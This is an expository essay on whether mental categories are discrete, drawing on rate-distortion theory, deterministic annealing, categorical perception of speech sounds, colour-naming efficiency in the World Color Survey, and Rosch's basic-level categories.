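The electrical engineer Kenneth Rose found a general condition for this change. Mao, Gray and Linder (2010), in *Rate-Constrained Simulation and Source Coding IID Sources*, summarize the theorem from Rose (1994), in *A mapping approach to rate-distortion computation and analysis*. It applies to a continuous, real-valued input with squared error as the distortion. The best set of reconstructions is continuous only if the rate equals the Shannon lower bound, which for a single variable is

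R(D) ≥ h(X) − ½ log₂(2πeD)

Otherwise the best set is discrete. If the input also has a bounded range, the set is finite, a result that Mao and colleagues credit to an earlier paper by Fix.

The two sides of the bound are equal exactly when the input has the same distribution as Y + Z, where Y is the reconstruction and Z is independent Gaussian noise with variance D. In other words, the input distribution has to be a blurred copy of the reconstruction distribution.

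The proof in Merhav's notes starts by supposing that the best reconstructions include a whole interval, however short. No small shift in any of these reconstructions can improve the code. This means that the function

g(y) = ∫ p(x) λ(x) e^(−β(x−y)²) dx

has to be flat across the interval. Here p(x) is the density of the inputs, β sets the price of distortion, and λ(x) is 1 divided by the average of e^(−β(x−y)²) over the reconstructions. The function g is a Gaussian blur of p(x)λ(x), and Gaussian blurs are so smooth that one that is flat on any interval is flat everywhere. That is possible only if p(x)λ(x) is constant. The density p(x) is then proportional to 1/λ(x), which is the distribution of reconstructions blurred by a Gaussian. So if the reconstructions include even one short interval, the bound holds with equality.

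A single Gaussian variable always meets the bound. If it has variance σ², the best reconstructions at any distortion D below σ² are also Gaussian, with variance σ² − D. A limit on the rate therefore doesn't make it optimal to divide the variable into categories, however few bits the coder has.

By contrast, a variable spread evenly between 0 and 1 never meets the bound, because its density ends abruptly and no Gaussian blur has such an edge. Its best reconstructions are therefore always finite in number. Martínez writes in one note that a discrete optimum depends on the world being "clumpy", but in another he gives a uniform distribution as a case where discrete signals never stop being optimal. The theorem supports the uniform example, so discrete codes can be optimal without any clumps, and a single Gaussian clump isn't enough to produce them.

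The theorem also gives categories whose separation matters only at low rates. As the allowed distortion shrinks, the coder uses more points, spaced more closely. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the Shannon lower bound becomes nearly exact for most smooth densities as the distortion approaches zero. A continuous code is then almost as good as the discrete optimum.

### Splitting as the temperature falls

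Deterministic annealing, a method for finding good groupings, shows the categories appearing one split at a time. Mavridis and Baras (2021), in *Online Deterministic Annealing for Classification and Clustering*, describe it as minimizing

F = D − TH

where D is the expected distortion, H is the entropy, which measures how random the assignment of inputs to prototypes is, and T is a parameter called the temperature. At a given temperature, an input x goes to the prototype μ with probability

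p(μ|x) = e^(−d(x,μ)/T) / Σ e^(−d(x,μ′)/T)

where the sum is over all the prototypes μ′. Each prototype then moves to the average of the inputs, weighted by these probabilities. The algorithm repeats the two steps until the prototypes settle, lowers the temperature a little, and starts again.

At a very high temperature, every input is equally likely to go to any prototype, so the prototypes all sit at the average of the inputs and act as one. As the temperature falls, they stay together until it reaches a critical value, then separate.

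We can work out the critical value for squared error. Take two prototypes at the average of a group of inputs, and move them apart by a small distance δ each, in opposite directions along a line on which the inputs have variance s². The cost F changes by approximately

δ²(1 − 2s²/T)

The change is positive above T = 2s², so the prototypes go back together, and negative below it, so they move apart. The group therefore splits along the direction in which it is most spread out, at a temperature of twice its variance in that direction.

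In Martínez's world, the largest variance of the whole population is about 22.1, so the first split comes at a temperature of about 44. Once each cluster has its own prototype, the variance around that prototype is about 1 in every direction. The next critical temperature is therefore about 2 for every cluster in every direction, and the continuum appears at that temperature.

*Deterministic annealing, clustering, and optimization*, a Caltech thesis, describes the sequence of splits as a hierarchy of fuzzy clusterings. The clusters are fuzzy because an input between two prototypes can be assigned to either. At these temperatures the set of categories is discrete but membership is graded, which is one of the mixtures we distinguished at the start. Membership becomes all-or-nothing only as the temperature approaches zero.

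The splits are not just a quirk of the algorithm, because annealing is equivalent to computing the rate-distortion function, as Rose's 1998 review, *Deterministic annealing for clustering, compression, classification, regression, and related optimization problems*, shows. The review also shows that the temperature is inversely proportional to the slope of the curve, so lowering the temperature allows the coder more bits. The number of categories jumps even though the number of bits allowed grows smoothly.

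### Hues on a circle

The coloured discs are a case where compression doesn't produce categories. Suppose all hues are equally common and each is represented by a point on a circle of radius 1. The distortion is the squared distance in the plane between a hue and its reconstruction.

Any code that is optimal for these hues can be rotated so that it treats each hue as it previously treated the hue 10 degrees away. Since all hues are equally common, the rotated code has the same rate and distortion. Averaging the code over all rotations also leaves the expected distortion unchanged. It can't raise the rate, because mutual information is a convex function of the code, which means that the rate of an averaged code is never higher than the average rate of the codes that went into it. The averaged code is therefore also optimal, but it has no boundaries, because it treats every hue the same way.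 Unless the rate is zero, its reconstructions form a continuum.

For example, a code with four equal arcs has a rate of 2 bits. The best reconstruction for each arc is the average of its points, which is slightly inside the circle, and the expected squared error is about 0.19. Averaging this code over all rotations gives one that outputs a hue chosen uniformly at random from those within 45 degrees of the true one. The new code has the same error, and its rate is still exactly 2 bits because it also narrows the hue down to a quarter of the circle.

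The continuous code can do better than the arcs if it uses nearby hues more often than distant ones. Its error then falls to about 0.13, the lowest possible at the same rate. A code with fifty evenly spaced hues and random assignments could come extremely close to this, so the continuous code has an advantage over a few categories but almost none over a fine grid.

This is consistent with the theorem about real-valued inputs, because a hue on a circle needs two coordinates, and a set of reconstructions in a plane can include a continuous curve without containing any filled area. The circle's shape also matters. If we cut it at one point, straighten it into a line and measure squared error along the line, the theorem applies and the best set of reconstructions is finite, because the line has ends.

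The argument holds only if all hues are equally common and errors of the same size are equally bad everywhere on the circle. If red and green objects were common and yellow ones rare, rotating a code could make it worse, and a coder might do best with separate categories. Researchers can test whether this is how people's colour names arise.

### Few bits or few signals

Limiting a coder's rate is different from limiting its number of signals. A coder with only two signals has two categories whatever its inputs are like, so its discreteness is assumed, and the distribution of inputs affects only where the boundary goes. When only the rate is limited, the coder may use any number of signals, so a best code with only four would be an informative result.

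For a single Gaussian variable with a variance of 1, the best code depends on whether the number of signals or the rate is limited. A coder with two signals does best to report whether the value is above or below average, and its expected squared error is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. If the rate is limited to 1 bit instead, the lowest possible expected squared error is 0.25, and the best reconstructions form a continuum.

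A coder can reach an error of 0.25 by sending the value itself over a wire that adds Gaussian noise with a variance of one third, then making the best estimate at the other end. The wire carries exactly 1 bit about the value. This coder has no categories, since what it sends is a continuous quantity that the noise makes imprecise.

A coder that sends zeros and ones can also approach 0.25 if it encodes long blocks of values together. Mao and colleagues prove that as such codes approach this limit, the distribution of their reconstructed values approaches the theoretical optimum, which here is a continuous Gaussian. Discrete signals therefore don't by themselves show that the concept they carry is discrete.

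Which of these limits is more realistic probably depends on the part of the mind. Noise in a nerve cell limits its rate without giving it a fixed list of states, whereas a vocabulary has a limited number of words. There may also be constraints that neither limit captures. Martínez points out that four signals are computationally much simpler than a probability distribution over a continuum of signals, which could favour categories even where a continuous code would be just as accurate at the same rate.

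## Speech sounds and colour names

Researchers can vary a speech sound or a colour in small, measured steps, and people still describe the results with a few letters or words. A person might lose the differences between steps before choosing a label, which would make the internal code discrete, or might keep them and put a discrete label on a continuous code.

### The boundary between b and p

To say "ba" or "pa", a speaker closes the lips, releases them, and sets the vocal folds vibrating. Voice onset time (VOT) is the delay between the release and the start of the vibration. English b has a shorter VOT than p. VOT can take any value, but listeners report only two consonants. *Gradient effects of within-category phonetic variation on lexical access* (McMurray, Tanenhaus and Aslin, 2002) reports that people typically label syllables with a VOT below 15 ms as b and those with a VOT of 25 ms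 or more as p.

The boundary depends on the consonant. Sharma, Marsh and Dorman, in *Relationship between N1 evoked potential morphology and the perception of voicing*, tested ten listeners and found an average boundary of 27.5 ms between ba and pa, but 46 ms between ga and ka. Listeners therefore hear a 35 ms delay in voicing as p if the speaker closes the lips, but as g if the closure is at the back of the mouth. The boundary also moves with the speed of the surrounding speech.

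### Identification and discrimination

The classic experiment on speech categories varied a different cue, the starting frequency of the second formant, which is a resonance of the vocal tract. Liberman and colleagues (1957), in *The Discrimination of Speech Sounds Within and Across Phoneme Boundaries*, changed this frequency in 14 equal steps that take the consonant from b through d to g.

The experiment tested whether equal acoustic differences are easier to hear when they cross a boundary between consonants than when they fall within one consonant. In the identification test, listeners heard one syllable at a time and named its consonant. In the discrimination test, they heard two different syllables, A and B, and then a third, X, that repeated one of them. They had to say which one X repeated, but did not have to name anything.

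Suppose a listener keeps only the category of each sound. If A and B receive different labels, the listener picks the one whose label matches X. If they receive the same label, the listener guesses. With two categories, and with A labelled b a proportion p of the time and B a proportion q, the expected share of correct answers is

½ + ½(p − q)²

If people call one syllable b 95% of the time and another 85% of the time, a listener should tell them apart correctly 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. If the proportions are 85% and 15%, the figure rises to 74.5%. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations of Speech Across Tasks* defines perception as categorical when identification predicts discrimination in this way.

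Liberman and colleagues found that listeners discriminated speech sounds best near the boundaries between categories, and later experiments found the same pattern for voice onset time (VOT). Listeners don't have to name the sounds in a discrimination test, so the fact that their performance still depended on the named categories seemed to show that they hear only the category. The pattern is more reliable for consonants than for vowels, so even this evidence did not support the claim for all speech.

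A peak in discrimination does not require separate states, however. Suppose the internal code for a VOT of v milliseconds is

s(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(v − 17)))

Every VOT then has its own value of s, but the code is stretched near 17 ms and compressed elsewhere. Two sounds 10 ms apart differ by about 0.10 in the code if their VOTs are 0 and 10 ms, but by about 0.64 if they are 12 and 22 ms. With a little noise in memory, the second pair would be much easier to tell apart, even though the code is continuous.

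The test may also encourage people to use labels. Listeners have to remember A and B until they hear X, and "b, then d" is easier to remember than the exact quality of two syllables. Gerrits and Schouten (2004) argue in *Categorical perception depends on the discrimination task* that perception can look more or less categorical depending on the discrimination test.

### Differences within a category

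Response times gave early evidence that listeners keep more than the category of a speech sound. If they kept only the category, two sounds that they always call b should have the same effects on everything they do afterwards. McMurray and colleagues cite experiments by Pisoni and Tash (1974), in which people took longer to identify and discriminate sounds closer to the category boundary. Listeners also rate some examples of a consonant as better than others. Neither result on its own rules out a discrete code, because noisy categorization could make people hesitate near the boundary, and they could base their ratings on that hesitation.

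McMurray and colleagues designed a stronger test using eye movements. Seventeen students saw four pictures, such as a bomb, a palm, a lamp and a ship, heard a word, and clicked on the picture it named. The key words came from six pairs, including beach/peach and bear/pear, with the VOT set to one of nine values from 0 to 40 ms. An eye tracker recorded where the students looked before they clicked. More looks at the peach during the word "beach" suggest that the listener is considering "peach" more.

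The clicks showed the usual steep change, with a boundary at about 17 ms. To study differences within a category, the researchers discarded every trial in which the student clicked on the competitor. In the remaining trials, students who chose the beach still looked at the peach more often as the VOT approached the boundary. The trend appeared on both sides of the boundary, and it remained when the researchers left out 15 and 20 ms, the two values nearest the boundary. Looks at the unrelated pictures did not change with VOT.

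A defender of discrete categories could reply that averages conceal all-or-nothing events. If a student briefly mishears "beach" as "peach" on 2% of trials at 0 ms and 10% at 10 ms, then corrects the mistake, the average will look gradual. But the two words differ only in the first consonant, so nothing later in the word can correct the mistake. A listener would have reason to reconsider only if they had kept some acoustic detail along with the wrong category. So this explanation also seems to require a code finer than the category.

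The detail also lasts. VOT had an effect both from 300 to 1,100 ms and from 1,100 to 1,900 ms, although in the later period the trend for words heard as starting with p was no longer statistically significant once the values nearest the boundary were removed. McMurray, Tanenhaus and Aslin (2009), in *Within-category VOT affects recovery from “lexical” garden paths*, used longer words to test whether the detail survives over several syllables, and found that VOT within a category affected how listeners recovered after starting to recognize the wrong word. A plausible reason for keeping the detail is that a listener who has heard a poor b can more easily change it to a p when the rest of the word requires one.

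The gradual effect became much weaker when the four response options were letters instead of pictures and participants were told to listen for the first sound. *Gradient sensitivity to within-category variation in words and syllables* (McMurray, Aslin and colleagues, 2008) compared such tasks in five experiments. It also found gradual effects with recordings of natural speech, so the original result was not a product of the synthesizer.

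When an experiment forces a choice between two labels, the average response also doesn't show whether a listener's category is graded. Suppose two listeners each call a certain sound p on 70% of trials and b on the rest. The first hears a rather p-like sound every time, while the second hears a clear p on most trials and a clear b on the others. Only the first has a graded category. *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* (2025) discusses this problem and an alternative in which listeners mark a point on a line between the two sounds. The first listener's marks should cluster about 70% of the way towards the p end, and the second's should fall near the two ends.

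*Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years* (2025) found that children's speech categorization becomes both more gradient and more consistent as they grow up. Older children also switch more abruptly between two labels, which is usually taken as a sign that their categories are becoming discrete. The abrupt switching could instead reflect less noise, even as their categories become more gradient.

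McMurray (2022), in *The myth of categorical perception*, concludes that the classic pattern is an artifact of the experimental tasks. On this view, listeners' early representation of speech sounds is largely continuous, and they keep fine detail because they may need it. Eye-tracking evidence supports this well for voice onset time, but it shows only what detail listeners can still use, so some part of the brain may also sort the sounds into categories.

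### Evidence from the brain

Toscano and colleagues (2010) used scalp electrodes to separate early processing of a sound from the later response to its category. The follow-up *Perception of continuous acoustic cues in speech* summarizes the result. The N1, a wave that occurs about 100 ms after a sound begins, varied with VOT regardless of whether the sound was a b or a p. The P3, a wave at about 450 ms that is larger when a listener detects a target, reflected the category but also varied with VOT within it. The sounds differed in VOT, so the result may not hold for other consonant contrasts.

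The best evidence for a discrete code comes from electrodes on the surface of the brain. In *Categorical speech representation in human superior temporal gyrus* (2010), Chang, Rieger and colleagues recorded from four patients who were awake during surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour. A grid of 64 electrodes covered part of the posterior superior temporal gyrus, a cortical area involved in processing speech. The patients heard 14 syllables, 25 times each. The syllables ranged from ba through da to ga, and the starting frequency of the second formant changed by 100 Hz from each syllable to the next.

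The researchers trained a classifier for every pair of syllables to tell from the brain activity which one the patient had heard. Pairs that the classifier confused had similar neural responses. A clustering algorithm then sorted the responses into three groups, and from about 110 ms after the sound began, the groups matched the consonants that people hear. Responses to the first four syllables, all heard as ba, were indistinguishable. No patient had to name a syllable during the recording, so a spoken answer cannot explain the grouping.

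Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that the area encodes consonants and not gradual acoustic changes. It is good evidence that the responses group by consonant, but weaker evidence that they carry no information about differences within a consonant. Even for the easiest pairs, the classifier was right only 78–79% of the time, so it could have missed these smaller differences. An algorithm set to find three clusters will also find three in a smooth continuum, so the informative result is where the boundaries fell. When the researchers arranged the responses in a plane by similarity, position along one axis was linearly related to the formant's starting frequency.

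Other recordings found acoustic detail as well as categories. *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code* (2020) used VOTs from 0 to 50 ms and found separate populations of neurons that responded more strongly to b or to p. Each population's response also varied with VOT within its preferred category. *Neural Decoding Reveals Concurrent Phonemic and Subphonemic Representations* reports that the brain represents phonemes and the finer differences within them at the same time. *Dynamic acoustic-to-categorical representations of phonemes and prosody* (2026) found acoustic representations in every region it examined along one of the brain's speech pathways, and categorical ones only in the auditory cortex and part of the left temporal lobe. Both emerged within 200 ms and overlapped in time, but the acoustic ones peaked earlier.

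Parts of the cortex group these consonants before a listener has to report anything, so the discreteness isn't only in the label. But the grouping stretches or supplements the continuum without replacing it, and listeners can still use differences that they never report. The strong reading of the 1957 experiment, that listeners keep only the category, is therefore wrong at least for voice onset time.

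### The World Color Survey

Colour names differ more between languages than the example of b and p suggests. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages add basic colour words in a fairly regular order, starting with dark and light, then red, then green and yellow, then blue. The World Color Survey later collected colour names in 110 languages of non-industrialized societies. Native speakers named 330 chips that covered a grid of hues and lightness levels, each chip as saturated as possible.

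Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*, used these data and a similar study of American English to test whether colour words are an efficient code. Their model is closely related to the rate-distortion trade-off. A speaker sees a colour U, has a meaning M in mind, and chooses a word W. A listener hears W and tries to infer U. A meaning is a blurred region of CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. The blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 units, about the distance at which people can comfortably distinguish two colours.

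The model compares naming systems by a quantity from the information bottleneck method:

F = I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The first term, complexity, is the number of bits a word carries about the speaker's meaning. The second term, accuracy, is the number of bits the word carries about the colour. An efficient system minimises F, and β sets the weight of accuracy relative to complexity.

A word cannot carry more information about the colour than about the meaning it expresses, so I(W;U) is never larger than I(M;W). This means that F cannot fall below zero when β is 1, and a language with a single word for all colours achieves zero. At higher values of β, extra words can lower F. Along the curve of best possible systems, one more bit of complexity adds 1/β bits of accuracy.

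For each language, Zaslavsky and colleagues found the value of β at which it came closest to the optimum. The average was 1.03, so the complexity of a typical language stops at about the point where another bit of complexity would add less than 0.97 bits of accuracy. The average shortfall from the optimum, measured as the excess in F divided by β, was only 0.18 bits.

To test whether any sensible set of colour words would come this close, the researchers made 39 variants of each language's system by rotating its categories around the hue columns of the chart. In 93% of the languages, the real system came closer than all 39 variants, and in the others it came closer than most of them. If the colours formed a perfectly symmetrical circle and speakers needed to mention all of them equally often, every variant would tie with the original, so at least one of these conditions must be false. The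 first clearly is, because the chips form an irregular shape in CIELAB, with yellow particularly prominent.

### Soft boundaries

The most efficient systems in this model do not have sharp boundaries. A speaker with meaning m uses the word w with probability

q(w|m) ∝ q(w) e^(−β D(m, w))

where q(w) is how often the word occurs overall and D(m, w) measures how far the listener's interpretation of the word is from what the speaker meant. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) Suppose two words are equally common and "blue" fits a chip better than "green" by 1 unit of D. With β at 1.03, speakers should call the chip blue 74% of the time. For a difference of 3 units, they should do so 96% of the time. The change is gradual because a sharper one would raise the complexity by more than the extra accuracy is worth.

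The boundaries become sharp when β is very large, but by then each of the 330 chips has its own word. A system with a few words and perfectly sharp boundaries is therefore never the best compromise for these colours.

Zaslavsky and colleagues compared this model, which limits complexity in bits, with one based on earlier work by Regier, Kemp and Kay, which limits the number of words and gives every chip a single name. In the table, "unequal need" means that people have to mention some colours more often than others. A mismatch of 0 means that the model's names agree with a language's names as well as two speakers of that language agree with each other, and 1 means that the two sets of names are unrelated.

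| Model | Need for different colours | Shortfall | Mismatch, full naming data | Mismatch, most common names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | Unequal | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Fixed number of words | Unequal | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Information bottleneck | Equal | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Fixed number of words | Equal | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The two models predict the most common name for each chip about equally well, but the information bottleneck is much better at predicting how often speakers use each name. A map that shows only the most common name for each chip therefore makes a language look more discrete than it is, and leaves out the data that distinguish the two models.

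The researchers estimated unequal need from the naming data, which is slightly circular. They limited the problem by testing the model on languages left out of the estimate. But the model fits the full data much worse with equal need, so its good fit depends partly on assuming unequal need, which nobody has measured independently in most of these societies.

A language can also appear to have soft colour boundaries when each of its speakers has sharp ones, because the naming data for each language average over speakers. If 70 out of 100 speakers always call a chip blue and the other 30 always call it green, the result looks the same as if every speaker called it blue 70% of the time. Having the same people name each chip several times would help to separate these possibilities. Colour names are thus ambiguous in the same way as forced choices between b and p, except that the answers can vary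 between people as well as between occasions.

### How colour categories split

As β rises, the optimal system splits into more categories, as in deterministic annealing. Each new category starts with a small share of the uses and grows gradually. Near a split, speakers often disagree about the names of the affected colours.

Three languages in the survey show the stages. The model places Culina just after green separates. Green is not the most common name for any chip in Culina, so it is missing from a map that shows only each chip's most common name, but it is visible in the naming probabilities. Agarabi and Dyimini both come after the next split, which separates blue. Dyimini has a clear blue category, while Agarabi speakers still show low agreement about blue.

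The order of the splits roughly follows Berlin and Kay's, except that yellow appears first in the model, followed by black, white and red. The languages with the simplest colour systems have black, white and red but no dominant yellow. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that these languages may be efficient without being optimal. The survey compares languages at a single point in time, so it doesn't show any language moving through this sequence.

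In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) tested how a language could become efficient without anyone designing it. Their neural networks learned colour names from earlier networks and used the names to communicate. This combination led to efficient systems similar to human ones, and did so more clearly than learning alone or communication alone.

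### Perception or use

There are two main accounts of why colour categories fall where they do. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007) argued that languages divide an irregular perceptual space in a nearly optimal way. The other account is that people develop precise words for the colours they need to talk about. *Color naming across languages reflects color use* (Gibson et al., 2017) found that languages let people communicate more precisely about warm colours than cool ones, and that the objects people talk about tend to be warm-coloured.

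*Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) reanalyses this evidence and finds that the shape of perceptual space could by itself explain the advantage of warm colours, but also finds signs of communicative need that perception does not explain. This seems a reasonable compromise, although need is difficult to measure. In the main study by Zaslavsky and colleagues, estimates of need from image statistics fitted the naming data less well than estimates inferred from the naming data itself.

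Neither account needs perception to be discrete. The boundaries follow from distances in a continuous space on the first account, and from how often people mention each region of that space on the second. The bands people see in a rainbow, where the wavelength of the light changes smoothly, do not show that colour vision has only seven states, because people can usually also see the colour change within a band. Perception may well exaggerate some differences in hue, though, as it does near the boundary between b and p.

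The information bottleneck model cannot be used to settle this issue, because continuous perception and discrete words are built into it. Its success shows that the two together are enough to produce categories very like those of real languages. For colour, the evidence therefore favours the view that the discreteness lies in the label. Even the labels are only partly discrete, because the probability of using each word changes gradually from one colour chip to the next.

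### Speech and colour in artificial networks

Researchers can confuse codes with labels just as easily when they test neural networks. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) asked models that accept images to name colours. One prompt, based on Berlin and Kay's experiment, required a single word and ruled out compounds such as "blue-green" and modifiers such as "yellowish" and "light". A second prompt allowed any simple name or description. The first prompt makes a model answer in separate categories, whatever its internal representation is like. The probabilities the model gives to "blue" and "green" as the hue changes would be more informative, because they correspond to the naming probabilities in the human data.

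A description can also pick out an exact shade without containing all the information about it. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour chips to a listener. The paper takes 38,975 rounds in which the listener chose correctly, represents each target as a point in CIELAB, and tries to infer that point from a language model's representation of the speaker's words. In such a game, "the blue one" fits thousands of shades but can be enough to identify the target if the other chips are red and yellow. Bhalla and colleagues' finding that colour varies smoothly in the activations of Llama 3.1-8B is more direct evidence about the code, and it favours a continuum.

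For speech, the training method may introduce the categories. HuBERT, a network trained on audio without transcripts, learns by predicting which cluster each hidden stretch of sound belongs to, so its targets are already discrete. The clusters come from simple acoustic measurements in the first stage of training and from the network's own earlier activations in the second.

*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) followed HuBERT and a similar network, wav2vec 2.0, through training. Early in training, simple probes could recover pitch, stress and the boundaries between speech sounds from the lower layers. The identity of each sound became easier to recover throughout training, and in HuBERT's second stage this information moved to the upper-middle layers. Comparing the two stages after equal amounts of training showed that the change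 of training targets caused the move. As with other probes, their success does not show that the network stores the categories as separate states.

Speech networks may instead represent a contrast such as b and p by a direction in their activations. *[b] = [d] − [t] + [p]* (2026) reports that adding the difference between d and t, which is voicing, to p gives approximately b. These sounds are discrete, but a network could add any fraction of the difference, so the same direction could represent a continuum of voicing.

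Listeners also assign the same sound to different categories depending on its context. *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models* (2026) tested for this adjustment with lexical tone, the use of pitch to distinguish words. Earlier evidence of it in networks came mostly from those further trained on tasks with explicit linguistic categories. The new results suggest that training on audio alone may not be enough, and that some effects of context may require labelled examples. If so, some of the category-like behaviour of speech networks comes from human labels, and a network trained without them would be a better test of whether sound alone produces categories.

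## Everyday objects and the basic level

Hue and voice onset time are single variables that an experimenter can change in small steps. Everyday objects differ in many ways at once, and the differences tend to go together. Animals with feathers usually have wings, for example, and animals with fur usually don't. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) argued that because of such correlations, the world contains separate kinds of thing before anyone names them. They opposed the common view in psychology and anthropology that children perceive a continuum and learn from other people where to divide it.

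They also argued that one level of a taxonomy follows these divisions best. The same object can be a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, but people usually call it a chair. They called chair the basic level, furniture superordinate and kitchen chair subordinate, and reported twelve experiments on how the basic level differs from the others.

### What members of a category share

In the first experiment, 200 students listed the attributes of tools, saws, hacksaws and other things from nine taxonomies. Each student saw names from only one level, and an attribute counted if at least six of the 20 students who saw a name listed it. Seven judges then added or removed attributes when they all agreed. The table gives the average number of attributes per category in seven of the taxonomies, using the levels the researchers expected.

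| Taxonomy | Superordinate | Basic | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

In the first four rows, the largest increase comes between the superordinate and the basic level. The final list for furniture was empty, the list for chairs included legs, a seat and a back, and the list for kitchen chairs added nothing more. Two more participants each examined 20 real or pictured examples of nine kinds of object, and their lists contained every attribute on the judges' lists for those kinds. The pattern is therefore not just a product of how people remember names.

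In the second experiment, participants described the muscle movements they would make when using each object. A movement counted as shared if at least four of 20 people mentioned it at the same point in the same activity. The superordinate categories of artefacts and fruit had at most four shared movements, while the averages at the basic level ranged from 11.7 for furniture to 21.3 for fruit. The number of shared movements was no different at the subordinate level than at the basic level, presumably because people put on jeans in much the same way as other trousers.

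To rely less on words, the researchers also compared shapes. They traced photographs of 64 objects, four from each of 16 basic categories, and adjusted the outlines to the same size and orientation. They divided the area two outlines shared by the area only one of them covered. In 15 of the 16 categories, an object overlapped more with members of its own category than with other members of its superordinate category. In the six categories that contained clear subordinates, narrowing the comparison to a subordinate usually increased the overlap again, but by much less.

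In the fourth experiment, students tried to identify the average of two outlines. When both outlines came from the same basic category, such as chairs, students named the average correctly 78% of the time. When they came from different basic categories, such as a chair and a table, the average had no distinctive shape of its own, and students could identify the superordinate category (furniture) only if one of the original objects was still recognizable.

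Overlap is a continuous measure, so the shapes are better evidence for separate kinds than attributes such as "has legs", which are already yes-or-no. But the researchers chose the categories in advance. Their furniture categories were chairs, tables, sofas and beds, with no separate sample of benches or stools. The experiment therefore shows that chairs resemble each other more than they resemble tables, but not that a gap separates chairs from everything else.

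### Recognizing, sorting and naming

The other eight experiments tested whether people rely on the basic level. In one, 45 students heard a name, saw a photograph, and pressed a key to say whether the name was right. For correct names, they took an average of 535 ms at the basic level, 591 ms at the superordinate level and 659 ms at the subordinate level.

Hearing an object's basic name also helped people detect it. Another 80 students glimpsed a card for 200 ms through a patterned mask and had to decide which side showed an object. They were right 90% of the time after hearing the basic name and 88% after the subordinate name, but only 69% after the superordinate name and 81% with no name. The last two figures did not differ significantly. In a similar experiment, the basic name reduced the time people needed to recognize two identical photographs from 601 to 554 ms, but the superordinate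 name did not help. A plausible reason is that people know what shape to look for when they hear "chair" but not when they hear "furniture".

Young children had little trouble with basic categories. Given three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing, 3-year-olds paired two cats or two cars correctly 99% of the time. When the correct pair was a cat and a dog, or a car and a train, they were right only 55% of the time, and guessing would give 33%. By age four, children were almost perfect at both. In a harder task with 16 pictures, nearly all 5- and 6-year-olds sorted shoes with shoes, but only half sorted all the clothing together. The 3-year-olds could name only 65% of the basic pairs, so they weren't simply matching names.

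When adults wrote down names for 54 pictures, they gave 1,595 basic names, 14 subordinate names and one superordinate name. They knew nearly all of the subordinate and superordinate names too, and the superordinate word was often more common in written English than the basic one. In recordings from her first stage of language learning, one child used almost no object names from other levels. American Sign Language had consistent signs for 90% of the basic artefact and fruit categories the researchers asked about, compared with 33% of the superordinate and 8% of the subordinate ones.

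These results agree well with each other, but they don't isolate a cause. Objects in a basic category have similar shapes, similar uses and a familiar shared name. Rosch and colleagues accept that any of these could help a child sort pictures.

### Tree, fish and bird

The last three rows of the table don't fit the expected pattern. The researchers had classed tree, fish and bird as superordinate, with maple, trout and eagle at the basic level. They followed the anthropologist Brent Berlin, who had found that names for plants generally develop first at the level of the genus, such as oak or maple. But the students listed ten attributes for trees and only one more, on average, for particular kinds of tree. In the other experiments, the results for tree, fish and bird were also like those for chair, a basic-level category.

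Rosch and colleagues consider two explanations. The first is that the genera are not fully separate. Across all the species in North America, oaks overlap with maples in tree shape, leaf shape and type of seed. Berlin replied that people who create a folk taxonomy live in one area and see only a few of these species, so the genera they meet can still be distinct. The second explanation is that the students lived in cities and didn't know the differences. English has many single-word names for genera, such as maple and trout, which suggests its speakers once paid more attention to this level.

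The authors favour a compromise in which biological taxonomies have two possible basic levels, and people's knowledge determines which one they use. The point about local species also matters for discreteness, because a gap between oaks and maples can exist in one forest and disappear when we add trees from the rest of the continent. A sharp category may therefore summarise one person's surroundings well without marking a boundary in nature.

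### Two principles

Rosch and her colleagues explain the basic level with two principles. The first, cognitive economy, is that a category should give a person as much information as possible for as little effort. Narrow categories allow more predictions, because someone who knows that a thing is a hacksaw can predict more about it than someone who knows only that it is a tool. But there are more narrow categories, and many of the differences between them don't matter for what the person is doing.

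The second principle is that the perceived world has structure. Some combinations of attributes are common, and others rarely or never occur. The structure an animal perceives depends on what it can detect and do, so smell would matter more in a dog's categories than in ours. People can also ignore or exaggerate correlations, but on this account they can't create categories of this type where the attributes are unrelated.

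But correlation is not enough to produce separate kinds. Taller people tend to be heavier, but there is no gap between tall, heavy people and short, light ones. If such a population formed a single Gaussian cloud, however elongated, there would be no reason for a coder with few bits to divide it. The argument for natural kinds of object therefore depends on missing combinations, such as animals with both feathers and hooves.

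### Why a middle level can be best

Rosch and colleagues proposed that basic categories have the highest cue validity. The validity of an attribute f as a cue to a category c is P(c|f), the probability that a thing with the attribute belongs to the category. Wings, for example, are a good cue to birds. A category's total cue validity is the sum of these probabilities over all the attributes.

This score can't pick out a middle level, because it never falls as a category grows. Every saw is a tool, so a thing with teeth is at least as likely to be a tool as a saw. The same is true of every other attribute, so tool always scores at least as high as saw, and a category that contains everything scores highest. The 1976 paper acknowledges this in a footnote, which says that the paper's own measure isn't a true probability and also depends on the attributes that members have in common. The paper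 doesn't give a formula that combines the two considerations.

The psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter supplied one in 1985. They called it category utility:

CU(c) = P(c) Σ [P(f|c)² − P(f)²]

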